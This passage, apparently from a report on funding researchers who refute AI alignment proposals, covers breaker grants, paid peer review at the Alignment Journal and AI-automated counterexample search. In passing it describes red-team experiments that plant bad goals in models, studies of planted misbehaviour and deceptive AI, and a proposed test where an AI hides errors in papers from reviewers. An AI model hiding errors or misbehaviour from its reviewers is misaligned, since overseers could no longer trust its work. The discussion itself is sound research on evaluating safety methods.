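One experiment in the team's plan does give breakers a job. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) gives a model bad goals, using any training data and methods within a limit on computing power. Other researchers then apply an alignment method to the model without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour is left. If a lot is left, the method has failed on that model, but the project has a result even if little is left, because the researchers have measured how well the method resisted a determined attack.

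### Getting paid when nothing breaks

UK AISI's payment rules are less suited to a search that may find nothing. It pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. At the end of the grant, it checks the final report to see "whether all agreed outcomes have been met".

If the agreed outcome is a counterexample to some claim, a researcher who searches carefully and finds none hasn't delivered, and so has a strong reason to submit a trivial objection. If the outcome is a report on ten serious attempts to refute the claim, the researcher can deliver it whether or not any attempt succeeds. The rules allow either wording, because shortlisted applicants spend four weeks revising their plans with a research sponsor before the final decision. But applicants must first reach the shortlist with 500 words on the problem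 and another 500 on deliverables and timing.

Early success can also make a schedule outdated. A researcher who refutes the claim in the second month doesn't need four more months of attempts, and would do better to look for repairs or attack a different claim. A funder who sets fixed milestones would reward the researcher for carrying on as planned.

These rules also favour people with an employer. Applicants must name a university, nonprofit or company, although the guidance mentions independent researchers elsewhere. Commenters like those who won Christiano's 2018 bounty would probably have to find an organisation to apply through and then wait a month for the first payment.

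### What the Alignment Journal accepts

UK AISI asks applicants for up to five relevant publications, patents or other outputs. A researcher who has published refutations only as forum comments will look weaker on this question than one who has published proposals as papers, so a journal that takes refutations could also help researchers who write them win grants.

The Alignment Journal invites refutations, impossibility theorems, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why the attempt failed. Every submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A conceptual argument is acceptable if it is "precise enough to be wrong", which excludes the generic objection that designers always miss something.

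Editors apply three main criteria:

- **Correctness:** the claims must deserve belief, and the author must give caveats as much prominence as their seriousness warrants.
- **Insight:** the work must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems.
- **Value:** for at least some alignment researchers, the work should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

The value criterion excludes objections that are correct but trivial. Someone who found a typo in the proof of the main debate theorem would be right, but no researcher should read about that first. Lang and colleagues' CUDA example would do well on all three criteria because it holds for any rater who sees only a log.

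Experimental refutations are harder to publish. The Alignment Journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models, but its editors reject without review any attack that doesn't engage with theory, and any evaluation of what a model can do or tends to do without a conceptual advance. A team that had only tricked one chatbot into misbehaving would have to publish elsewhere. Wen and colleagues' study would have a better chance if it led with its general finding about planted misbehaviour.

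A search that finds nothing doesn't fit neatly into any of the kinds of negative result that the journal lists. The nearest is the failed formalisation, which must come with an explanation of why it failed. If a breaker could explain why ten different attacks on a protocol all failed, the explanation might amount to a proof that the protocol resists attacks of that kind, and editors would probably welcome it. A breaker who ran out of ideas and can't explain the failures has much less to offer them.

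Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proposed the off-switch game, and Vanessa Kosoy, who won three AI Alignment Prize awards for constructive rather than critical work. Christiano and Irving are on the advisory board, whose members don't normally handle papers. In such a small field, most people who can judge a refutation have built something that others might refute. That experience may make them better judges, but anyone attacking the off-switch game would want an editor other than Hadfield-Menell. An adviser can act as an ombudsman and hear complaints about editors.

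### Paid review and public criticism

The bounty on natural latents didn't cover the close reading with which Harwood and Gillen found a flaw in the proof. Academic reviewers do similar work, usually for nothing. The Alignment Journal planned to pay them, most likely $500 to $2,000 for each review, and put forward a schedule as a starting point:

- $100 plus $20 for every page, not counting appendices
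- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary of the reviewers' findings, which the journal called a reviewer abstract

For a 20-page paper, a standard review that arrives a week early would earn $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. At $1,200, Harwood and Gillen would have earned about $60 an hour for their first 20 hours of checking. The journal considers about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, since it estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

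Under this schedule, the basic fee is the same for finding a fatal error as for confirming that a paper is sound. But the proposed rules give less public credit for finding the error, because the Alignment Journal planned to publish reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts. A reviewer whose objection leads to a rejection can't earn the extra $300 or sign an abstract, and the journal keeps the reviewer's name confidential, though the reviewer may still publish the comments independently. The journal could correct this cheaply by paying for a short public note on why a proof failed, but some authors might then be afraid to submit.

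A smaller drawback of paying reviewers by the page is that it can underpay them for short but difficult papers. The basic fee is $200 for a five-page refutation and $900 for a 40-page proposal. Short refutations are often quicker to check, but a dense five-page proof may take a reviewer as long as a rambling 40-page essay. The Alignment Journal suggested that fees could also depend on a paper's difficulty and the editor's discretion.

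The journal's organisers also foresaw that reviewers who used to work out of goodwill might lose interest once there was a fee, or suspect that editors pay more for favourable reviews. Some people can't accept payment, including most UK AISI staff, so the journal would offer to give their fees to charity. The organisers said they would change or drop the payments if the payments did more harm than good.

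They tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for an abstract. This came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference.

The abstracts from ODYSSEY show how a journal can publish criticism that falls short of a refutation. Demski submitted a paper on when an agent would trust its own method of making decisions. In his abstract, he criticised earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems also relied on strong assumptions and required copies of the agent to be able to recognise each other. He still recommended the paper to anyone interested in the subject. Readers who wanted to use the theorems would learn their conditions before starting on the proofs.

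Authors have some control over these warnings. If they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change an abstract, they can withdraw the paper, and then the Alignment Journal publishes nothing. An editor who has already spent $3,000 on reviews might prefer to soften the wording. The organisers expected conflicts over abstracts at ODYSSEY, but there were very few.

### The first submissions

*The Alignment Journal* opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a "review summary" with every paper. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund that has also joined the Alignment Project, paid for the journal's first year.

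At that time the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review, and two of them were largely about how methods fail. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* reviews the limitations of 23 methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including debate and shutdown buttons, though it finds several of them promising. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* works out when an AI could pass an idealised test of its values and still cause a catastrophe by optimising too hard. Neither paper aims to refute a particular published result. It is too early to say whether the journal will attract many such refutations, or how its editors will treat them.

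Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper, and editors decide whether the volunteer has the right expertise. This could suit breakers, because someone who suspects that a claimed guarantee is false can ask to review the paper, spend a few weeks trying to refute the guarantee, and earn a fee even if it holds. On launch day, the Alignment Journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for the four papers.

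### What a breaker grant could promise

A review lasts a few weeks and covers one paper. A longer search for counterexamples would need a grant whose terms make sense even if the search finds none. The terms below are this report's suggestion, not any funder's policy. The example is about prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments, and uses Li and colleagues' measure of how sensitive an argument is to errors.

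| Term | What the grantee promises | Example for a six-month grant |
|---|---|---|
| Target claim | To attack a written claim that the builder has accepted as fair | For at least 90 per cent of correct verdicts on medium-sized software changes, there is a supporting argument with a sensitivity below 10 |
| Attempts | To log each attempt, with its assumptions and the reason it failed | Try 30 software changes picked at random, then look for especially awkward ones |
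| Stopping rule | To stop at a time or result fixed in advance | Stop after six months, or once the builder and an outside expert accept that the claim is false, and spend any remaining time on repairs |
| Final report | To publish a report whatever happens | Give the number of failures, the attacks that didn't work and the places nobody looked |

Because the sample is random, nobody has to trust the breaker's talent for the result to be useful. If a tenth of all such changes had no suitable argument, a sample of 30 would include none of them only about 4 per cent of the time, so finding no failures would be good evidence for the claim. If the claim is true, seven or more failures would occur less than 3 per cent of the time. The builder should have a chance to supply any argument the breaker couldn't find, because otherwise the test may measure only how hard the breaker tried. The awkward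 cases can't show how common failures are, but they may show what causes them.

A pen-and-paper search for flaws has no random sample, so the funder has to estimate how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the funder thinks there is an even chance that a proposal has a decisive flaw. If the breaker would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that one exists to 29 per cent. If the breaker would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. An expert can help the funder make this estimate by reading the log to see whether the breaker tried the obvious attacks.

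A funder could also test the breaker by including a proposal with a flaw that only the funder knows about. A breaker who misses it probably misses other flaws too. Finding it is weaker evidence of skill, because success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, as Wen and colleagues found with misbehaviour.

Breakers might pad a log with attempts they never expected to succeed, particularly if the funder paid for each one. The funder would do better to pay for time and have an outsider check a few entries at random. The grant could also include a delayed bonus, paid only if a counterexample proves decisive, because otherwise a breaker earns the same for finding nothing in six months as for making an important discovery. But if the bonus is too large, the grant becomes a prize contest, and only people who can afford to lose will take on the hardest targets.

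## Whether breaking is undervalued next to building

Even with sensible terms for breaker grants, a funder has to decide how many to offer and how much money to take from builders to pay for them. One view is that funders pay too little for breaking, because a single refutation can redirect many people's work. Another is that breakers earn less because failures are easier to find than solutions. Some think that shallow objections are already plentiful and that only deep refutations deserve more money. The small share of contest money that went to breakers is consistent with all three views.

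### What a refutation can save

Irving comes closest to arguing that breaking is undervalued. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which makes a podcast about AI, he argued that a result showing that alignment is hard is "extremely valuable as a publication and should be celebrated as such". He wants researchers to celebrate positive and negative results equally. He points to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where three famous results each show that a family of proof methods can't settle whether P equals NP. Later researchers therefore know not to rely on those methods alone. Reed, his interviewer, adds that a negative result about alignment could justify slowing AI development, moving money to other methods or ruling out an unsafe way of training.

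Irving was talking about recognition and didn't say that funders spend too little on breaking. But anyone who accepts his argument can try to put a price on it. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A funder plans to spend $2 million over two years on developing a proposal, and a breaker asks for $50,000 to attack it first. The attempt has a 20 per cent chance of finding a decisive flaw, and if it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the builders heed it and stop. On average, the attempt saves

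$2,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $200,000,

or four times what it costs. This assumes that the builders would otherwise have spent all the money before anyone noticed the flaw. If somebody would soon have found it anyway, the attempt saves much less.

| When somebody would have found the flaw anyway | Spent by then | Average saving | Saving minus the $50,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years or never | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
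| After one year | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| After six months | $500,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| After three months | $250,000 | $25,000 | −$25,000 |

So the attempt is worth paying for only if the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than six months. The saving is also smaller if the builders can reuse some of their work in a repaired version, as debate's proponents did.

Breakers can be wrong too. Suppose the attempt has a 5 per cent chance of persuading the builders to drop a sound proposal worth $4 million. They would save $2 million in costs but lose the $4 million in value, so this risk reduces the average benefit of the attempt by $100,000. In the first row of the table, that leaves a net gain of $50,000.

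The value of an attempt to break a proposal also depends on how many came before it. The 20 per cent chance might combine a 30 per cent chance that the proposal has a decisive flaw with a two in three chance that a breaker finds it. A second breaker working independently would then have about a 7 per cent chance of finding a flaw that the first one missed. That is worth about $67,000, which still covers the cost, but a third attempt would be worth only about $22,000. A funder could therefore be spending too much on breaking one proposal while spending too little on others.

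The value of breaking a proposal also depends on how much development spending it can redirect. If the funder planned to spend $100,000 on the proposal instead of $2 million, the same attempt would save only $10,000 on average. Most contest entries have no development budget, so refuting one saves very little unless the refutation also covers proposals that somebody plans to develop. Snyder's proof is valuable because it applies to a large class of shutdown designs that people may still propose.

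Wasted money may be the smaller part of the harm a flaw does. In most fields, people eventually discover a mistake by using the product or method that contains it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind. If developers trust a mistaken safety assessment, they may deploy a misaligned AI before anybody catches the error. Somebody would have found the flaw eventually, but too late to prevent the deployment. This is the best argument for paying more for counterexamples than the calculation suggests, though it applies only to methods that a developer might use.

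### Are failures easier to find than solutions?

The case for current prices starts from the claim that breaking a proposal takes less effort than building one. The Alignment Journal describes a 2025 proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu that ranks academic tasks by how much intelligence they require. Writing a paper requires the most, followed by reviewing it, checking the review, and judging an argument between the author and the reviewer. Allen-Zhu and Xu used the ranking to argue that AI could arbitrate such disputes, and didn't discuss pay. But if a proposal takes a year to write and a week to refute, a breaker who earns a fiftieth as much as the builder earns about the same per week. Christiano relied on a similar difference in effort when he chose to do his research on paper.

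In one experiment, early language models seemed worse at breaking programs than at writing them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 324 incorrect programs submitted to programming contests. For each program, a model had to write an input that met the problem's rules and produced a wrong answer. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on less than 9 per cent of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48 per cent of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct program for comparison barely helped.

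Much stronger models have replaced o3-mini, so these numbers are out of date, but the way Sinha and colleagues chose the programs still matters. They preferred programs that had passed every official test until a human expert broke them. They also generated random tests without looking at the incorrect code, and discarded the 58 of 403 programs (about one in seven) that failed them. The study therefore compares solving a problem with finding a subtle error in someone else's solution. It doesn't show that errors in general are hard to find, and the random tests exposed some without anyone having to understand the program.

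Even if breaking is usually easier than building, funders may still pay for too little of it. Suppose the attempt in the earlier example cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, with the same chance of success. It would then need to save the builders only about two and a half weeks of wasted work to pay for itself. The breaker might reasonably earn less for each attempt, but the funder should pay for more attempts, including attacks on smaller projects. If breaking takes less effort, that is a good reason not to pay breakers and builders the same amount per paper, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the whole budget between them.

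### Plenty of objections, few refutations

Christiano's 2018 bounty reflected a view somewhere between these two. He wanted critics to rule out the natural repairs, and none of the three winners did.

AI has since made ordinary criticism cheap. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and detecting technical errors was among the measures with the biggest differences. But the system was weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and it tended to nitpick. Almost half of the reviewers said it had caught things people would struggle to catch, and a similar share said it had missed things people would have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of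 the paper.

A criticism saves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and a builder shouldn't abandon a proposal because of it unless the flaw is decisive. One $50,000 refutation that shows why every obvious repair fails could be worth more than a thousand objections at $1 each.

The view that deep refutations are scarce has the most evidence, although nearly all of it comes from academic papers and computer programs. This view also explains why the other two seem plausible. People who mostly see quick objections conclude that breaking is easy, while people who remember obfuscated arguments or the obstacles to resolving P versus NP conclude that it is very valuable. A funder who paid more for every objection would mainly get more nitpicks. Paying more for refutations that still hold after attempts to repair the proposal would at least direct money to the kind that is scarce.

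### Who shares the credit for a repair

A breaker may also contribute to a later success. One researcher, who won a prize for an older ELK proposal, suggested in a comment on ARC's announcement of the first contest winners that Scott Viteri should get 25 per cent of the money. The researcher estimated that they would have been only about half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Viteri, and believed that ARC did give him that share. Viteri later won a prize for a proposal of his own.

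The 25 per cent comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing what a group has earned. The rule averages how much each member adds across every order in which the members could have joined. If the researcher joins first, they have half the chance of producing the idea alone, and Viteri's comment adds the other half. If Viteri joins first, his comment adds nothing by itself. The average of one half and zero is a quarter, which is Viteri's share.

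A funder can apply the same rule to a repair. If the builder would have been *q* times as likely to produce the repair without the breaker's criticism, the breaker's share is (1 − *q*)/2. The share is at most half because criticism alone doesn't repair anything. Turner won $2,500 for whitelisting and a solution to the flaw that Demski had stressed, and Demski got nothing. If half of that prize was for the solution, and Turner would never have looked for it without Demski's criticism, Demski's share would have been $625. If Turner would have been half as likely to find it without the criticism, Demski's share would have been about $310.

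The sums are small, and the rule relies on a builder's honest guess about what would have happened otherwise. A builder who wants to keep the money can say that the flaw was obvious. Viteri's comment may not have been a criticism, so the case is a precedent for sharing credit with commenters, not specifically with breakers. A larger weakness is that the rule divides only the value of what people went on to build. If a refutation ends a line of work and no repair follows, there is no prize to share, even though such a refutation may save the most money.

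Salaries and reputation fill some of this gap. Barnes didn't co-write the two repairs to debate that Irving worked on, but OpenAI employed her when she found the flaw, and Irving, who had hired her, credited her experiments when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. Researchers can also earn academic credit without offering a repair. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argued that a supposed proof that P is not equal to NP, published in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for a central problem. Their comment is itself a peer-reviewed article, although it doesn't propose a better proof.

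### What criticism costs new builders

Someone who publishes their first alignment proposal will probably see it broken, especially under the worst-case standard. An established researcher can treat this as routine, but a newcomer with no salary may conclude that they aren't good enough, or keep their next idea private. Funders have little evidence about how often this happens and can't estimate it reliably, but if they leave it out of their calculations, they in effect assume it never happens.

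Criticism also takes time to answer. If a draft attracts 40 objections and each takes half an hour to consider, the author spends 20 hours on them, even if only two objections matter. The Alignment Journal plans to use AI to check papers for significant problems before sending them to reviewers. If the system proves accurate enough, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors automatically. The organisers acknowledge that this would shift work from editors to authors, and consider it justified only if the problems are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility. A funder could hold paid breakers to the same standard.

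Irving told 80,000 Hours that if senior managers lurk in a chat channel where junior researchers discuss unfinished work, the conversation moves into private messages. He was explaining how to run an organisation that uses a lot of AI, but public criticism of rough proposals could easily have the same effect. Breakers would then see fewer ideas, and see them later, after builders had spent more money on them.

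A funder who wants more breaking without losing builders can pay for proposals even when they turn out to be flawed. ARC's contest paid thousands of dollars for proposals that its own staff then broke, so the builders learned what was wrong and still had a reason to try again. A funder can also let builders ask for private criticism before they publish. Both approaches cost more than rewarding only critics, and the funder should budget for them.

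### The comparison with adversarial examples

Breakers have had high status for years in one field of machine learning, the study of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make an AI system misread it, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Many researchers have published defences against such inputs, and others have published attacks on those defences. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several recently published defences didn't work as claimed, and that many failed for related reasons. They won a best paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

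The award to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner shows that researchers sometimes honour refutations. It also fits the view that depth earns the honour, because their paper explained a pattern of failure that later builders could check for in their own work. But we can't infer from one award how breakers usually fare, and the same conferences also accepted a great many new defences.

Such a success is harder to repeat in alignment. A defence against adversarial examples is usually a working program with a numerical claim, such as that it will classify most images correctly if an attacker changes no pixel by more than a set amount. A breaker can run the program and measure how often it fails. Most of the alignment proposals in this report exist only on paper, so their builders can dispute whether a failure story is plausible. There were also many similar defences against adversarial examples, so one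 method of attack could refute several papers at once. Alignment has fewer builders, and they work on very different proposals.

The comparison is therefore most useful for the parts of alignment that people can already test. A funder who wanted to copy the success could ask builders to publish their code and state in advance what result would count as failure.

### Automated counterexample search

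AI has caused the biggest recent change in what it takes to break an idea. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for nearly thirty years. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem that resembles a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The hypothesis was that any method for finding a setting that obeys every rule, or showing that none exists, needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer because its exponent grows roughly as *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), slightly slower than *n*. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

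The refutation affected many other people's work at once, because researchers had proved many problems hard on the condition that the hypothesis is true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives several examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and points out that these problems may still be hard. But the theorems no longer give evidence of that, so somebody now has to look for another reason to believe each conclusion. Refuting an alignment assumption would create similar work.

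Searches like this can be cheap. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said it solved ten long-open mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each, but didn't reveal how many failed attempts it had also paid for. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that in a later and much larger release, OpenAI's AI solved 372 open problems, fewer than 10 per cent of those it tried. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, a solution costs about $20,000. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different releases and include proofs as well as refutations.

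In the earlier example, a $50,000 human attempt had to prevent $500,000 of wasted work to pay for itself. An automated attempt that costs $2,000, with a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw and the same 50 per cent chance that builders heed it, has to prevent only $40,000. If automated search works as well on formal alignment claims as on open mathematical problems, even a small grant to develop such a claim should include an attempt to break it.

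Easier search also makes it more likely that someone else would soon have found the same flaw. Anthropic's and OpenAI's AIs independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time (Samoilova, 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*). Neither refutation can have saved other researchers much time, because the other was about to appear. A human breaker who spends six months looking for a counterexample that a model could find next week is in the last row of the table or worse.

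### Understanding a refutation still takes work

The refutation still had to be understood and checked, and OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, who had co-written the reply about P and NP, to lead that work. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the announcement. OpenAI didn't pay them, according to Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The team also planned a working group to write a proof that people could fully read, and meetings to review it. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

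A builder needs this kind of explanation more than most readers do, because repairing a proposal depends on knowing which step fails and why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. Similarly, a proof checker can certify that a counterexample is correct without helping a builder understand why it works.

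Somebody also has to judge how much the refutation matters. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. The refutation is decisive against the hypothesis, but it doesn't help anyone solve a real scheduling problem. If an AI-produced counterexample to an alignment theorem arose only at such sizes, theorists should care about it, though a company might reasonably ignore it.

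Refutations that take little effort can also lead to more building. After an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points a fixed distance apart, a mathematician quickly wrote a paper that improved on the result, Gizmodo reported.

If funders want people to do this work, they will have to change what they give credit for. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries that universities may end up rewarding good prompts and access to expensive models. He recommends guidelines from a group of theorists, under which departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and thoroughly test whether the candidate understands them. A funder could similarly ask a breaker for one counterexample and spend an hour questioning them about possible repairs, instead of asking for a list of 50 counterexamples.

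### Do failure stories get cheaper too?

Irving expects theoretical alignment research to benefit especially from automation, because computers can check proofs. He told 80,000 Hours that models are already very good at expanding conjectures, proving them, finding counterexamples and running numerical experiments. People could then concentrate on choosing definitions and deciding how to model a superintelligent AI. Resolution is relying on this approach. If it works, a builder could test a dozen versions of a definition in the time it once took to test one.

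He also co-authored *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which explains where this stops working. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable AI. Crisp tasks have clear standards of success, but reasonable experts may disagree on fuzzy ones, and people's judgement of them can be systematically wrong. A formal counterexample to a stated claim is crisp, while a failure story is mostly fuzzy.

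A language model can write a failure story in seconds, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that checking will become harder. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and large volumes of work pressure reviewers to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with incorrect assessments that an AI is safe, but the same problems could produce convincing stories about failures that would never happen.

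Using AI to write failure stories can increase the human work needed to get a sound one. Suppose a person takes 10 hours to write a story, an expert takes 5 hours to check it, and one story in three is sound. Each sound story then takes an average of 45 hours of human work. If an AI writes the stories with almost no human work but only one in twenty is sound, each sound story takes an average of 100 hours of checking. With these writing and checking times, the AI saves human work only if more than one in nine of its stories is sound.

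Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same flaws. If ten people with different backgrounds fail to break a proposal, that is fairly good evidence in its favour, but the same result from ten copies of one model is much weaker evidence. A funder who uses automated breakers should therefore mix models from different developers and keep some human breakers.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar distinction but is more hopeful. He is especially optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and less so about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. But he expects automated experiments to help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. If so, sound failure stories could also become cheaper, though later than formal counterexamples.

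Building is also becoming cheaper, at least where success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect, and compares automated researchers with 28 people experienced in technical AI safety. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research, and the tests are only proxies for how an AI behaves in use. Each automated fix brings a new claim that somebody should try to break, so cheaper building may increase the demand for breakers.

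A breaker can sometimes turn a story about how a proposal fails into an example that a machine can check. Lang and colleagues did this by hand when they reduced the worry about deceptive AI to an agent, a log file and a few numbers. A model could now search thousands of such examples for the worst case. People would still have to judge whether that example resembles a real system, and their judgement would be as imprecise as the original story.

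Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help estimate how much work this judgement takes. One team would get an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The researchers would record which errors the second team missed and how well different review methods worked. A funder could run the same test with failure stories, some sound and some subtly impossible, and measure how many hours an expert needs to tell them apart.
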